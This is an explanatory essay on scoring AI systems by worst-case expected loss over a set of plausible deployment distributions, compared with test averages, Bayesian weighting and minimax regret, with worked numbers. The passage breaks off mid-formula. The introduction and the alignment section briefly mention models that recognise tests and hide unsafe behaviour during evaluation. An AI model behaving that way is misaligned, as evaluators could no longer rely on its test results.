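# Scoring AI systems by their worst expected loss over a set of distributions: does it beat the test average after deployment?

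## Test averages and what changes after deployment

AI developers usually score a system before release by running it on a collection of test cases and averaging the results. The average is a good forecast of how the system will perform after deployment, as long as the cases it meets there resemble the test cases. Where they may not, developers can list the mixes of cases that the system might plausibly meet, calculate the average under each, and report the worst. Probability theorists call that number a sublinear (or upper) expectation, and a plainer name for it is worst-case expectation.

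Regulators also rely on test averages. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, define a benchmark as a set of test data together with a metric. They expect benchmarks to be important under the EU AI Act for showing that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, and for deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists predicting worst-case risks among the persistent difficulties of benchmarking. One of several causes of the evaluation gap is that some models can tell a test from real use and may behave differently when tested. A more basic cause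 is deployment shift, which is any difference between the test distribution and the one the system meets in use.

### Expected loss and the test mean

A loss is a number for how badly a system did on one case. In the simplest version it is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so the average loss is the failure rate, and an accuracy of 97% is a loss of 3%. Lower is better. A case is an input $x$ (a request, say, or an X-ray) together with the outcome $y$ that settles whether the response was right. A distribution $P$ gives every possible case its probability. The expected loss of a system $h$ is its average loss over cases from $P$:

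$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(y, h(x))]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss function. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) the comparison of test and deployment takes the form of two such expectations for the same $h$, one under a "source" distribution and one under a "target" distribution.

Nobody can compute $R_P$ exactly for real traffic, because nobody has all of it. Evaluators instead estimate $R_P$ with the mean loss on $n$ test cases. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) justifies this by treating the test questions as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite population of questions. Under this assumption, the test mean converges on the population's expected loss as $n$ grows. For losses of 0 and 1 with mean $\bar{s}$, the standard error of the test mean is $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. If a system fails on 2.7% of 10,000 cases, the standard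 error is about 0.16 percentage points, and the 95% interval is roughly 2.4% to 3.0%.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and identically distributed. Independence means that drawing one case doesn't affect which others are drawn, and test cases often don't meet this condition. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) gives the example of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark that takes all its tasks from 12 Python repositories. Reading tests also tend to ask many questions about one passage. In such cases the mean still estimates the right quantity, but it is noisier than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller got a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages and 0.44 points without.

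"Identically distributed" means that every case comes from the same distribution $P$. A forecast about deployment also requires $P$ to be the distribution of cases the system receives after deployment. If it isn't, the test mean converges to the wrong value, so correcting the error bar doesn't help, and more test data only narrows the interval around that value.

It is often unclear which distribution a test set represents. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Neither measure necessarily reflects deployment, where users may ask quite different questions. The textbook procedure of randomly splitting one dataset into training and test parts makes the parts match each other, but it doesn't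 make them match deployment. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, warn that both parts can contain the same artefact, so a model can do well without the competence that evaluators credit it with. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat the distribution as part of the claim. They discuss automated driving, where a safety figure holds for certain roads, weather and traffic, and any wider conclusion needs more evidence.

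Some test sets differ from ordinary use on purpose. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (the document on a model's testing that accompanies its release), OpenAI reports error rates on conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that these rates "are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for "challenging" and "representative" prompts. A mean over hard cases is a good estimate of expected loss under a distribution of hard cases, but it doesn't predict the failure rate in ordinary use.

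*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing how well the average does when the test distribution is about as good as anyone can make it. The researchers drew conversations uniformly from the ChatGPT traffic of an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used a grading model to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, the forecast rates correlated at 0.91 (on a log scale) with the rates after release, and most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five. Replacing the recent traffic with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, raised the error factor from 1.75 to 2.44, so the stale distribution made the forecasts worse, but fairly modestly. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than simply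 assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the preceding model.

Here $h$ stays fixed, and the question is which number best describes it. Training a robust system is a separate problem, in which engineers adjust the system's parameters to lower its worst-case loss. Results about one problem do not automatically carry over to the other. A robust training method can produce a disappointing model even if the worst-case score describes that model accurately, and ordinary training can produce the model with the best worst-case score in a group. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) study evaluation. They estimate the expected loss of an arbitrary black-box prediction model in a new environment before anyone deploys it there, without changing the model.

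### What can change

Let $p(x)$ be the share of input $x$ in the test distribution $P$ and $L_P(x)$ the system's expected loss on that input. Let $q(x)$ and $L_Q(x)$ be the same quantities under the deployment distribution $Q$. The change in expected loss then splits into two sums:

$$R_Q - R_P = \sum_x \big(q(x)-p(x)\big)\,L_P(x) \;+\; \sum_x q(x)\,\big(L_Q(x)-L_P(x)\big)$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of a different mix of inputs, and the right-hand sum is the effect of different losses on the same inputs.

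Under covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes, and the system's expected loss on each kind of input stays the same. Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index report, *Learning curves*, that the schooling needed to understand the average user's input on Claude.ai, its chat product, fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years between November 2025 and February 2026. This is a small example of covariate shift if Claude handled prompts of each level equally well in both months.

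The coarse version of this is a change in group shares, where the inputs fall into a few groups and only the sizes of the groups change, not the mix inside each one. Over the same three months, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes this partly to students being on winter break and partly to an influx of more casual users. Shares can also change much faster. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that tax-related requests were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. On ChatGPT, requests for information grew from 14% to 24% of messages while writing fell from 36% to 24%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

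Conditional shift, which many papers call concept shift, is a change in the outcome or the loss for the same kind of input. For example, a Columbia Journalism Review article on chatbots and web search quotes ChatGPT's reply to a question about the capture of Nicolás Maduro, asked after the US military raid on Venezuela in January 2026. The reply began "That didn't happen". That answer would have been correct the day before the raid, so the loss on the question went from 0 to 1 with no change to the model or the question.

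The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives any probability. Deployment brings new support when users send inputs that had zero probability under the test distribution. For example, when an assistant such as ChatGPT gains a connector to an outside service, its users start sending requests that could not have appeared in earlier logs. Williams and colleagues list new tools and connectors, along with world events and seasonal patterns, among the reasons past traffic may stop matching future traffic. The test data provide no estimate of $L_P(x)$ for these new inputs, so they cannot be used to compute either sum in the formula above.

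Published examples and real shifts don't always fit neatly into these categories. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. If the test contained no night images either, this is also new support, which is the harder problem. Label shift changes how often outcomes occur but not what each outcome looks like, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. This changes both the mix of inputs and the odds of disease given the symptoms, so it usually contributes to both sums. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) relays the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow to assume for many common tasks.

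An evaluator who sees only the inputs may be unable to tell which kind of shift has happened. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave, after recorded customer activity has dropped. If the customer base has changed, an evaluator can estimate performance accurately by reweighting the old labelled cases to match the new activity levels. But if a fault in joining two data tables has lowered the recorded activity and the customers have not changed, the same reweighting does worse than the study's baseline.

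### Two models and two mixes

An example with invented numbers shows how the average loss can change when only the mix of requests changes. An assistant in an accounting product handles look-ups, drafting requests and tax questions, and its developer is choosing between two models. The loss is 1 for a failed request and 0 otherwise.

| Kind of request | Share in the test | Share later | Model A fails on | Model B fails on |
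|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ups | 70% | 40% | 1% | 3% |
| Drafting | 25% | 30% | 4% | 3% |
| Tax questions | 5% | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| All requests, test shares | | | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| All requests, later shares | | | 7.6% | 3.6% |

Model A's average failure rate on the test is $0.70 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 20 = 2.7$ percent, and the same sum for model B gives 3.1, so A has the better average-case score. With shares of 40% look-ups, 30% drafting and 30% tax questions, A fails on 7.6% of requests and B on 3.6%. The models and their failure rates on each kind of request are the same as before. Tax questions account for almost all of A's 4.9-point rise: their larger share adds 5.0 points, extra drafting adds 0.2, and fewer look-ups subtract 0.3. The test's error bar doesn't cover this change, since with 10,000 test cases, 7.6% is about thirty standard errors above A's test mean.

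A jump from 5% to 30% is large. The eightfold surge in tax requests to Claude was proportionally bigger, but it concerned one narrow topic, and the broad categories in the usage reports moved much less. To isolate the effect of changed traffic, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's, and compared the misbehaviour rates. The largest difference in any category was about 2.5-fold, slightly less than the 2.8-fold rise in A's failure rate in the example. However, those models were successive releases of one chat product, so the results are limited evidence of what happens when a model gains a substantially new ability.

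A's lead on the test was small, so B can overtake it with tax questions at far less than 30% of requests. If tax questions grow and the other two kinds shrink in proportion to their size, B moves ahead once tax questions pass about 7.5%. That is a relative increase of half, which is less than the rise of information seeking on ChatGPT and only slightly more than the weekend rise in personal use of Claude, from about 35% to just under 50%.

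Someone has to choose between A and B before release, without knowing the later shares. If the test shares hold, B's failure rate will be 0.4 points higher than A's. If the shares move to 40/30/30, A's will be 4.0 points higher than B's. Which score, computed before deployment, better predicts the level of loss in use, and which better ranks the two models? The answers can differ, since a score that overstates both models' losses threefold may still rank them correctly.

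## The worst-case expectation and the arguments for and against it

The distributions that an evaluator treats as plausible in deployment form the ambiguity set, written $\mathcal{Q}$ here. In symbols, the worst-case expectation, or worst-case score, is:

$$\overline{\mathbb{E}}[X] = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[X]$$

The loss $X$ is a function of the case, and for a system $h$ it equals $\ell(y, h(x))$. The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that the expected loss does not exceed under any distribution in the set. It equals the maximum when some distribution in the set reaches it, as in every example below. If the set holds only the test distribution, the formula reduces to the average-case score.

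Despite its name, a worst-case expectation is still an average over cases, and only the choice of distribution is worst-case. A system that fails disastrously on one request in a million can have a low worst-case expected loss, as long as no distribution in the set makes such requests common.

### Models A and B when shares may double

The developer of the accounting assistant was choosing between model A, which failed on 2.7% of test requests, and model B, which failed on 3.1%. Suppose the developer doesn't know what share of requests each kind will make up after deployment, but is confident that no share will more than double. Tax questions can then rise from 5% in the test to at most 10%, drafting from 25% to at most 50%, and look-ups from 70% to as much as 100%.

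To find A's worst mix, the developer fills it with the requests A handles worst, up to each limit. The result is 10% tax questions, 50% drafting and 40% look-ups, which gives A an expected loss of $0.10 \times 20 + 0.50 \times 4 + 0.40 \times 1 = 4.4$ percent. B fails equally often on look-ups and drafting, so its expected loss depends only on the share of tax questions. Its worst case is $0.10 \times 5 + 0.90 \times 3 = 3.2$ percent. B therefore has the better worst case, even though A has the better average on the test.

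The lower expectation is the lowest expected loss over the same set. It is 1.0% for A, if every request is a look-up, and 3.0% for B, if nobody asks about tax. So A's failure rate could lie anywhere from 1.0% to 4.4%, while B's stays between 3.0% and 3.2%. The worst-case score is only the upper end of each range, so it doesn't show that A could turn out much better than B.

The result also depends on what the limit applies to. Here it applies to kinds of request, and each model's failure rate on each kind stays fixed. If the developer instead let the share of any individual case double, the worst distribution would double the share of failed cases. A would score 5.4% and B 6.2%, so A would lead again. With losses of 0 and 1, a limit on individual cases multiplies every model's average loss by the same factor, up to a maximum of 100%, so it can't reverse a ranking.

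### Four axioms and a theorem

Instead of starting with a set of distributions, one can start with the properties that a cautious score ought to have. Peng (2010), in *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty*, defines a sublinear expectation as any rule that assigns a number to each $X$ and satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if $X \ge Y$ in every case, then $\overline{\mathbb{E}}[X] \ge \overline{\mathbb{E}}[Y]$. A system that does at least as badly as another on every case can't get a better score.
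- Constant preservation: $\overline{\mathbb{E}}[c] = c$. A system that loses exactly $c$ on every case scores $c$.
- Subadditivity: $\overline{\mathbb{E}}[X+Y] \le \overline{\mathbb{E}}[X] + \overline{\mathbb{E}}[Y]$. The score for two losses together is at most the sum of their separate scores.
- Positive homogeneity: $\overline{\mathbb{E}}[\lambda X] = \lambda\,\overline{\mathbb{E}}[X]$ for $\lambda \ge 0$. Measuring losses in cents instead of dollars multiplies the score by 100 and does nothing else.

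An ordinary expectation satisfies all four, and its subadditivity is always an equality. For a worst-case expectation the two sides can differ, as they do for model A. Over the set above, tax failures contribute at most 2.0 points, drafting failures at most 2.0 and look-up failures at most 1.0. These maximums sum to 5.0, but A's worst case is 4.4, because no single mix can be both all look-ups and half drafting. A developer who adds up a separate worst case for each type of failure will overstate the total.

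Any supremum of expected losses satisfies the four axioms, which is easy to check. The representation theorem is the converse: for any rule that satisfies the axioms, there is a set of expectations whose supremum it is. Peng's proof collects every linear expectation that never exceeds the rule's value. The supremum of this collection obviously can't exceed the rule either, so it remains to find, for each loss $X$, a member that reaches $\overline{\mathbb{E}}[X]$. On multiples of $X$ alone, one can simply set $I[aX] = a\,\overline{\mathbb{E}}[X]$, which is linear and never exceeds the rule. The Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result about linear functions, then extends $I$ to all losses without breaking that bound. Monotonicity and constant preservation make the extension a genuine expectation. (When there are infinitely many possible cases, the resulting probabilities may add up properly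 only over finitely many events at a time, unless one adds a continuity condition. This makes no difference for a finite test set.)

So an evaluator who accepts the four axioms is using an ambiguity set, whether or not anyone has written it down. The axioms don't determine which set to use, and it can hold anything from a single distribution to every distribution. If it holds every distribution, the score is the worst loss in any case, a result Peng sets as an exercise to prove. With losses of 0 and 1, every system that can fail at all then scores 100%, which is useless for comparing systems. All the useful scores lie between the two extremes, so the evaluator has to exclude some distributions to get one.

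Different sets can also give the same scores. Expected loss under a blend of two distributions lies between the expected losses under each, so adding blends to a set never raises the maximum, and an evaluator who includes two distributions has in effect included every blend of them. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* describes the resulting one-to-one match between lower expectations and closed, convex sets (sets that contain their own limits and blends).

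### The same definition in several fields

Fang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *Limit theorems with rate of convergence under sublinear expectations*, trace the definition to Peter Huber's 1981 book on robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when data depart somewhat from the assumed distribution. Huber called it the "upper expectation". According to Peng, Huber also gave the representation theorem for the case of finitely many outcomes.

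Peter Walley, whose 1991 book developed the theory of imprecise probabilities, used the term "upper prevision" and interpreted it in terms of betting. *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes (2020)* describes it as the lowest price at which a person would sell a gamble. The seller has to pay out whatever the gamble yields, so a seller who is unsure of the odds will want a price that covers the highest expected payout. If the accounting firm promised customers \$100 for every failed request, it would need to set aside \$4.40 per request for model A and \$3.20 for model B to be sure of covering its average payout under every distribution in the set.

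In finance, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath introduced coherent risk measures in 1999. A coherent risk measure gives the least capital that a bank must add to a risky position for a supervisor to accept it. Peng shows that this is a sublinear expectation with the sign reversed, because finance counts gains where the formula above counts losses. Artzner and his co-authors independently rediscovered the representation theorem, and Delbaen later proved it in general.

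One coherent risk measure, conditional value-at-risk, is roughly the average of the worst fraction of losses, say the worst 5%. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) restate the known result that, at 5%, this measure equals the worst-case expectation over the set of all reweightings of the original distribution that make no case more than 20 times likelier (one divided by 5%).

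Peng's contribution was to rebuild much of probability theory on this foundation, with new definitions of independence and identical distribution and new limit theorems. Statisticians and financial mathematicians arrived at the same definition, which is some evidence that it is a natural way to be cautious. But Walley's seller and the bank supervisor both want protection against loss. A developer may also want a forecast, and nothing in this history shows that the highest expected loss in a set is likely to be close to the actual one.

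### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives the best-known argument that a reasonable person may choose by the worst case. It begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 black and red balls, but in unknown proportions. People can win \$100 by correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns, and many prefer to bet on urn A whichever colour they have to name. No single probability fits this preference, because black and red from urn B would each need a probability below one half, and the two must sum to one. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people hold a set of probabilities for urn B and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility under any probability in the set.

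They then ask which preferences are consistent with this behaviour in general. The objects of choice are "acts", each of which gives a lottery over outcomes for every possible state of the world. In the example, releasing model A is an act and the state is the kind of request that arrives. The chance of failure is known for each kind, and the chance of each kind is not. There are six axioms:

- Weak order: the person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
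- Certainty-independence: a preference for $f$ over $g$ survives if the person mixes both, in the same proportion, with an act $h$ that gives the same lottery in every state.
- Continuity: if $f$ is better than $g$ and $g$ is better than $h$, then some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and some other mixture is worse.
- Monotonicity: if $f$ is at least as good as $g$ in every state, then $f$ is at least as good as $g$.
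- Uncertainty aversion: if $f$ and $g$ are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the person is not indifferent between all acts.

The theorem is that the first five hold exactly when there are a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set $C$ of probability measures such that the person ranks each act $f$ by

$$\min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\, dP$$

Adding the sixth axiom makes the set $C$ unique. If loss is the negative of utility, ranking by the highest minimum expected utility is the same as ranking by the lowest worst-case expected loss.

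The weakened independence axiom is the controversial part. Standard expected utility theory requires preferences to stay the same after mixing with any $h$, including one whose results depend on the state. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this requirement ignores hedging. Someone who knows nothing about urn B might judge a bet on red and a bet on black equally bad, because the urn might contain no balls of the chosen colour. But tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Someone who assigns a single probability to red could never gain from the coin toss, because it only averages the expected payoffs of the two bets.

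The theorem does not tell a developer which distributions to include in $C$, because in its usual reading $C$ is whatever set best describes a person's choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer another reading, in which $C$ is the set of distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. The axioms then imply the minimax rule that Abraham Wald proposed in 1950, which is to choose the option with the lowest maximum expected loss. Worst-case scoring of AI systems follows this statistical reading, so its results depend on whether the evaluator has listed the right distributions.

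### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would say that a developer who can list the plausible mixes can also say how probable each one is. Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so averaging it over several mixes $Q_j$ with weights $w_j$ gives the expected loss under one blended mix:

$$\sum_j w_j\, \mathbb{E}_{Q_j}[X] = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{Q}}[X], \qquad \bar{Q} = \sum_j w_j\, Q_j$$

The set then reduces to a single distribution, and the developer is back to one average. Suppose the developer gives weight $w$ to the mix of 40% look-ups, 50% drafting and 10% tax questions, and the rest to the tested mix. In percent, A's expected loss is $2.7 + 1.7w$ and B's is $3.1 + 0.1w$. They tie at $w = 25\%$, where both models fail on about 3.1% of requests. The developer should release A if the bad mix is less likely than that, and B if it is more likely. Going by the worst case amounts to setting $w$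 to 100%.

This reply is strong when records of earlier deployments exist. If one in ten of the firm's past products saw a shift of this kind, $w$ is about 10% and A is the better choice, at 2.9% against 3.1%. The reply is weaker for a new product with no such history. *G-Framework in statistics* (Sale, 2022) draws on Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. It also describes a later five-level scale of uncertainty. At the fourth level, even infinite data would not show how the data arise, for instance because the relevant quantities change too often to estimate. Traffic to a new kind of AI product may well be at that level.

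A developer who can't defend a single value of $w$ may still be able to defend a range. If $w$ could be anything from 0 to 40%, the worst case is 3.4% for A and 3.1% for B, so B is better. If the top of the range is below 25%, A is better. This is still a worst-case expectation, but over a smaller set of distributions, so there is no sharp line between the Bayesian's method and the worst-case method. Löhr and colleagues formalise this with a single decision rule that has one setting for how much of the tail of the losses counts and another for how wide the set of plausible distributions is. Particular settings give ordinary minimisation of expected loss, the maxmin rule, and Wald's minimax over individual outcomes.

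### Minimax regret

A third approach measures how much the developer loses by choosing the wrong model. *Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making* (Salač, Kupper and Sutter, 2025) defines regret as the loss from a decision minus the lowest loss that any available decision achieves under the same distribution. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage suggested in the 1950s, means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest.

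A's largest regret over the developer's set is 1.2 percentage points, at the 40/50/10 mix, where A fails on 4.4% of requests and B on 3.2%. B's largest regret is 2.0 points, when all requests are look-ups and B fails on 3% of them and A on 1%. A developer who follows minimax regret therefore releases A, even though the same set of distributions led to B under the worst-case rule.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better model |
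|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the test mix | 2.7% | 3.1% | A |
| Worst case, no share more than doubled | 4.4% | 3.2% | B |
| Bayesian average, 10% on the 40/50/10 mix | 2.9% | 3.1% | A |
| Bayesian average, 50% on the 40/50/10 mix | 3.6% | 3.2% | B |
| Largest regret, no share more than doubled | 1.2 points | 2.0 points | A |

The regret result depends on the possibility that look-ups rise to nearly 100%. If the developer could rule out look-ups rising above about 73%, B's largest regret would fall below A's 1.2 points, and the developer would choose B. So the good end of A's range can determine a choice based on regret, even though it has no effect on the worst-case score.

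Regret has the drawback that it depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose a model C fails on 5% of look-ups and never on anything else. At the 40/50/10 mix, C fails on only 2% of requests, so A's largest regret doubles to 2.4 points. B's stays at 2.0, and C's is 4.0, which occurs when all requests are look-ups. The developer should now release B instead of A, even though nobody is going to release C. Adding C doesn't change the worst-case scores of A and B, and C's own worst-case score is 5.0%. Regret also can't forecast the loss in use, since it only measures the distance from a competitor.

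### When one distribution decides the score

A common objection to the worst-case rule is that a single distribution can determine the result, however unlikely it is. Suppose the developer adds a mix of 40% look-ups, 30% drafting and 30% tax questions to the set. A's worst-case score rises from 4.4% to 7.6%. A Bayesian who gave this mix a 1% chance would raise A's score by only about 0.05 percentage points.

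Adding one mix to the set can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the colleague instead proposes a mix in which a tenth of requests are scanned receipts and the rest are the old kinds in their test proportions. If A fails on 10% of receipts and B on 50%, B's worst-case score rises to 7.8% while A's remains 4.4%, so A is ahead again. Two evaluators who disagree only about whether to include that mix would recommend different models.

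Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, proves a more extreme form of fragility, in which arbitrarily small changes to the distribution of tasks can overturn a claim that a system is generally intelligent. This happens if the changes reach what Majumdar calls "cliff sets", groups of tasks on which performance drops below a threshold. The result applies to claims with a pass mark, and expected loss is less sensitive to small changes. If losses are between 0 and 1, moving 1% of the probability from some cases to others changes the expected loss by at most 0.01. A worst-case score can still jump when the evaluator adds a distribution far from the others, because that distribution sets the score if its expected loss is the highest.

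It is useful to know that B does badly on receipts, so revealing this is not a flaw in the score. The score's real weakness is that it treats a barely plausible distribution the same as the tested mix and ignores any distribution just outside the set. Evaluators can reduce the problem by reporting which distribution produced the score, so that readers can judge whether it is realistic. They can also report how the score changes as the set grows. If no share may grow by more than a factor $k$ (between 1 and 2), A's worst case is $1 + 1.7k$ percent and B's is $3 + 0.1k$ percent, and these are equal at $k = 1.25$. The developer can therefore prefer B's worst-case score if shares might plausibly grow by more than a quarter, without having to defend a doubling.

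### The case from alignment research

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably behave as their developers intend, have their own reasons to distrust averages. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that alignment research has to show the absence of dangerous behaviour, whereas most AI research shows the presence of a capability. A success rate of 99.9% would be excellent for most purposes, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. Navaie cites aviation's design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, because alignment has no comparable base rates or well-defined failure modes. Navaie draws from it the principle that evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse.

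Part of this argument supports assigning larger losses rather than using a set of distributions. An evaluator can give a rare, catastrophic failure a loss large enough to dominate even an ordinary average. But the test may contain no example of that failure, and then neither the average nor a worst-case score computed from the same data will reflect it.

The argument for using a set of distributions is stronger when something pushes the distribution towards requests the model handles badly. Navaie mentions adversarial users, distribution shift, and models that hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation. An attacker who looks for the requests a model handles worst will produce a mix much closer to the worst one than to the tested one, so the worst-case score may be a fair forecast as well as a precaution. Customers of an accounting assistant have no such aim, and their mix of requests might move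 towards A's weak spots or away from them.

Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests can cover the inputs of a general-purpose system, and proposes a code for documenting and checking safety claims instead of a certificate of safety. In a pilot that Navaie coded alone, four of ten alignment papers reported worst-case or adversarial results. The sample is so small that the 95% interval runs from 17% to 69%.

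### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that combines a Bayesian prior with worst-case reasoning. It starts from the problem that a real environment is usually too complicated for an agent to represent exactly, so the true distribution won't be among a Bayesian agent's hypotheses. In infra-Bayesianism a hypothesis can be incomplete. For a sequence of bits, it might state that every second bit comes from a fair coin and leave the others entirely open. In the simplest version, such a hypothesis is a closed, convex set $\mathcal{Q}_i$ of all the distributions that fit the description. The agent takes the worst case within each set and averages over the sets with prior weights $\pi_i$:

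$$\sum_i \pi_i \,\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_i} \mathbb{E}_Q[X]$$

Suppose the accounting developer gives 80% to the hypothesis that the test shares will hold and 20% to the hypothesis that no share will more than double. A then scores $0.8 \times 2.7 + 0.2 \times 4.4$, or about 3.0%, and B about 3.1%, so A is slightly better. The models tie when the second hypothesis gets 25%, as in the Bayesian calculation, because the 40/50/10 mix is a worst mix for both. In general, different models have different worst mixes, and then the two calculations give different answers. The weighted sum still satisfies the four axioms, so by the representation theorem it is a worst-case expectation over a single larger set.

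The full theory also covers how the agent learns from evidence. The agent scales each distribution by the probability that distribution gave to the evidence, and records what it would have lost had it seen something else. Without this record, distributions that predicted the evidence badly could distort the worst case. The record also ensures that a plan that was best before the evidence arrived remains best afterwards.

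Critics object that worst cases can be arbitrarily far from what normally happens. For example, a person could have a stroke within seconds, but people don't plan their days around that possibility. Defenders reply that, under the theory, an agent assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves unspecified. Some hypotheses will put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that these are good ones. A hypothesis under which everything is lost whatever the agent does also doesn't affect its choices, because it adds the same amount to every option's score.

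Critics then point out that a few actions usually still matter in a doomed world. If a meteor might be about to hit, people could call their families, and an agent that always prepares for the meteor would spend a lot of time on such calls. Defenders concede this for an agent that doesn't assign the meteor a probability. If the meteor belongs to one hypothesis with a weight of, for example, 5%, the agent makes only those preparations that sacrifice little in the ordinary world. The reply works because the prior limits how much any one hypothesis can count, which a plain worst-case score doesn't do. An evaluator who wants the same protection for the accounting assistant has to supply the weights, which means answering the question about $w$ that the worst-case rule was supposed to avoid.

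## Ways to define the set of distributions

Model B had the better worst case in the accounting example because the set let the shares of whole kinds of request double. When the shares of individual requests could double instead, model A had the better worst case. Evaluators can build the set in several other ways, which differ mainly in what they hold fixed: the cases that can occur, the loss on each kind of case, or everything except one step in the process that generates the data.

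### A list of groups or sites

The simplest set is a list. The evaluator divides the test data into groups, such as hospitals, countries or months, and lets any one of them become the whole deployment population. If $R_k$ is the expected loss on group $k$, the worst case is

$$\overline{\mathbb{E}}[X] = \max_{1\le k\le m} R_k$$

Mixing the groups never raises this maximum, so the list covers every change in the groups' shares, however extreme. For the accounting assistant, the worst group is tax questions, which gives A a score of 20% and B 5%. An evaluator who thinks traffic made up entirely of tax questions is unrealistic can limit the groups' shares, as the doubling rule did.

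Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, suggest grouping data by class, by subcategory, or by when and where it was collected, because data from the same circumstances will probably change together. Cui and Chen (2026), in *Solving a class of distributionally robust optimization problems with sublinear expectation*, group by time alone. They cut a sequence of observations into consecutive blocks of equal length and take the highest block average. They recommend this for stock-market data, where it is unrealistic to assume that a long history follows one distribution.

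The list leaves out changes inside a group, such as one hospital's patients growing older, and groups that nobody thought to name. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model's error varied significantly across combinations of age and race, but looking at age or race separately did not reveal this. Listing every combination doesn't work well, because the groups soon become too small to test.

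### Every subpopulation above a given size

Li and his co-authors instead include all subpopulations that make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the test population. The evaluator picks some attributes $Z$ of a case, such as age and race, and a distribution $Q$ of those attributes belongs to the set if the test distribution $P$ is a mixture that contains enough of it:

$$P = aQ + (1-a)Q' \quad \text{for some } a \ge \alpha \text{ and some distribution } Q'$$

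This is the same as capping the density ratio at $1/\alpha$. The mixture gives each value of $Z$ at least $\alpha$ times its probability under $Q$, so each value is at most $1/\alpha$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$. Conversely, if the ratio is at most $1/\alpha$, subtracting $\alpha Q$ from $P$ leaves no negative probabilities, and the remainder, rescaled to sum to 1, can serve as $Q'$.

Let $\mu(Z)$ be the system's expected loss on cases with attributes $Z$. The worst case is then

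$$W_\alpha = \inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

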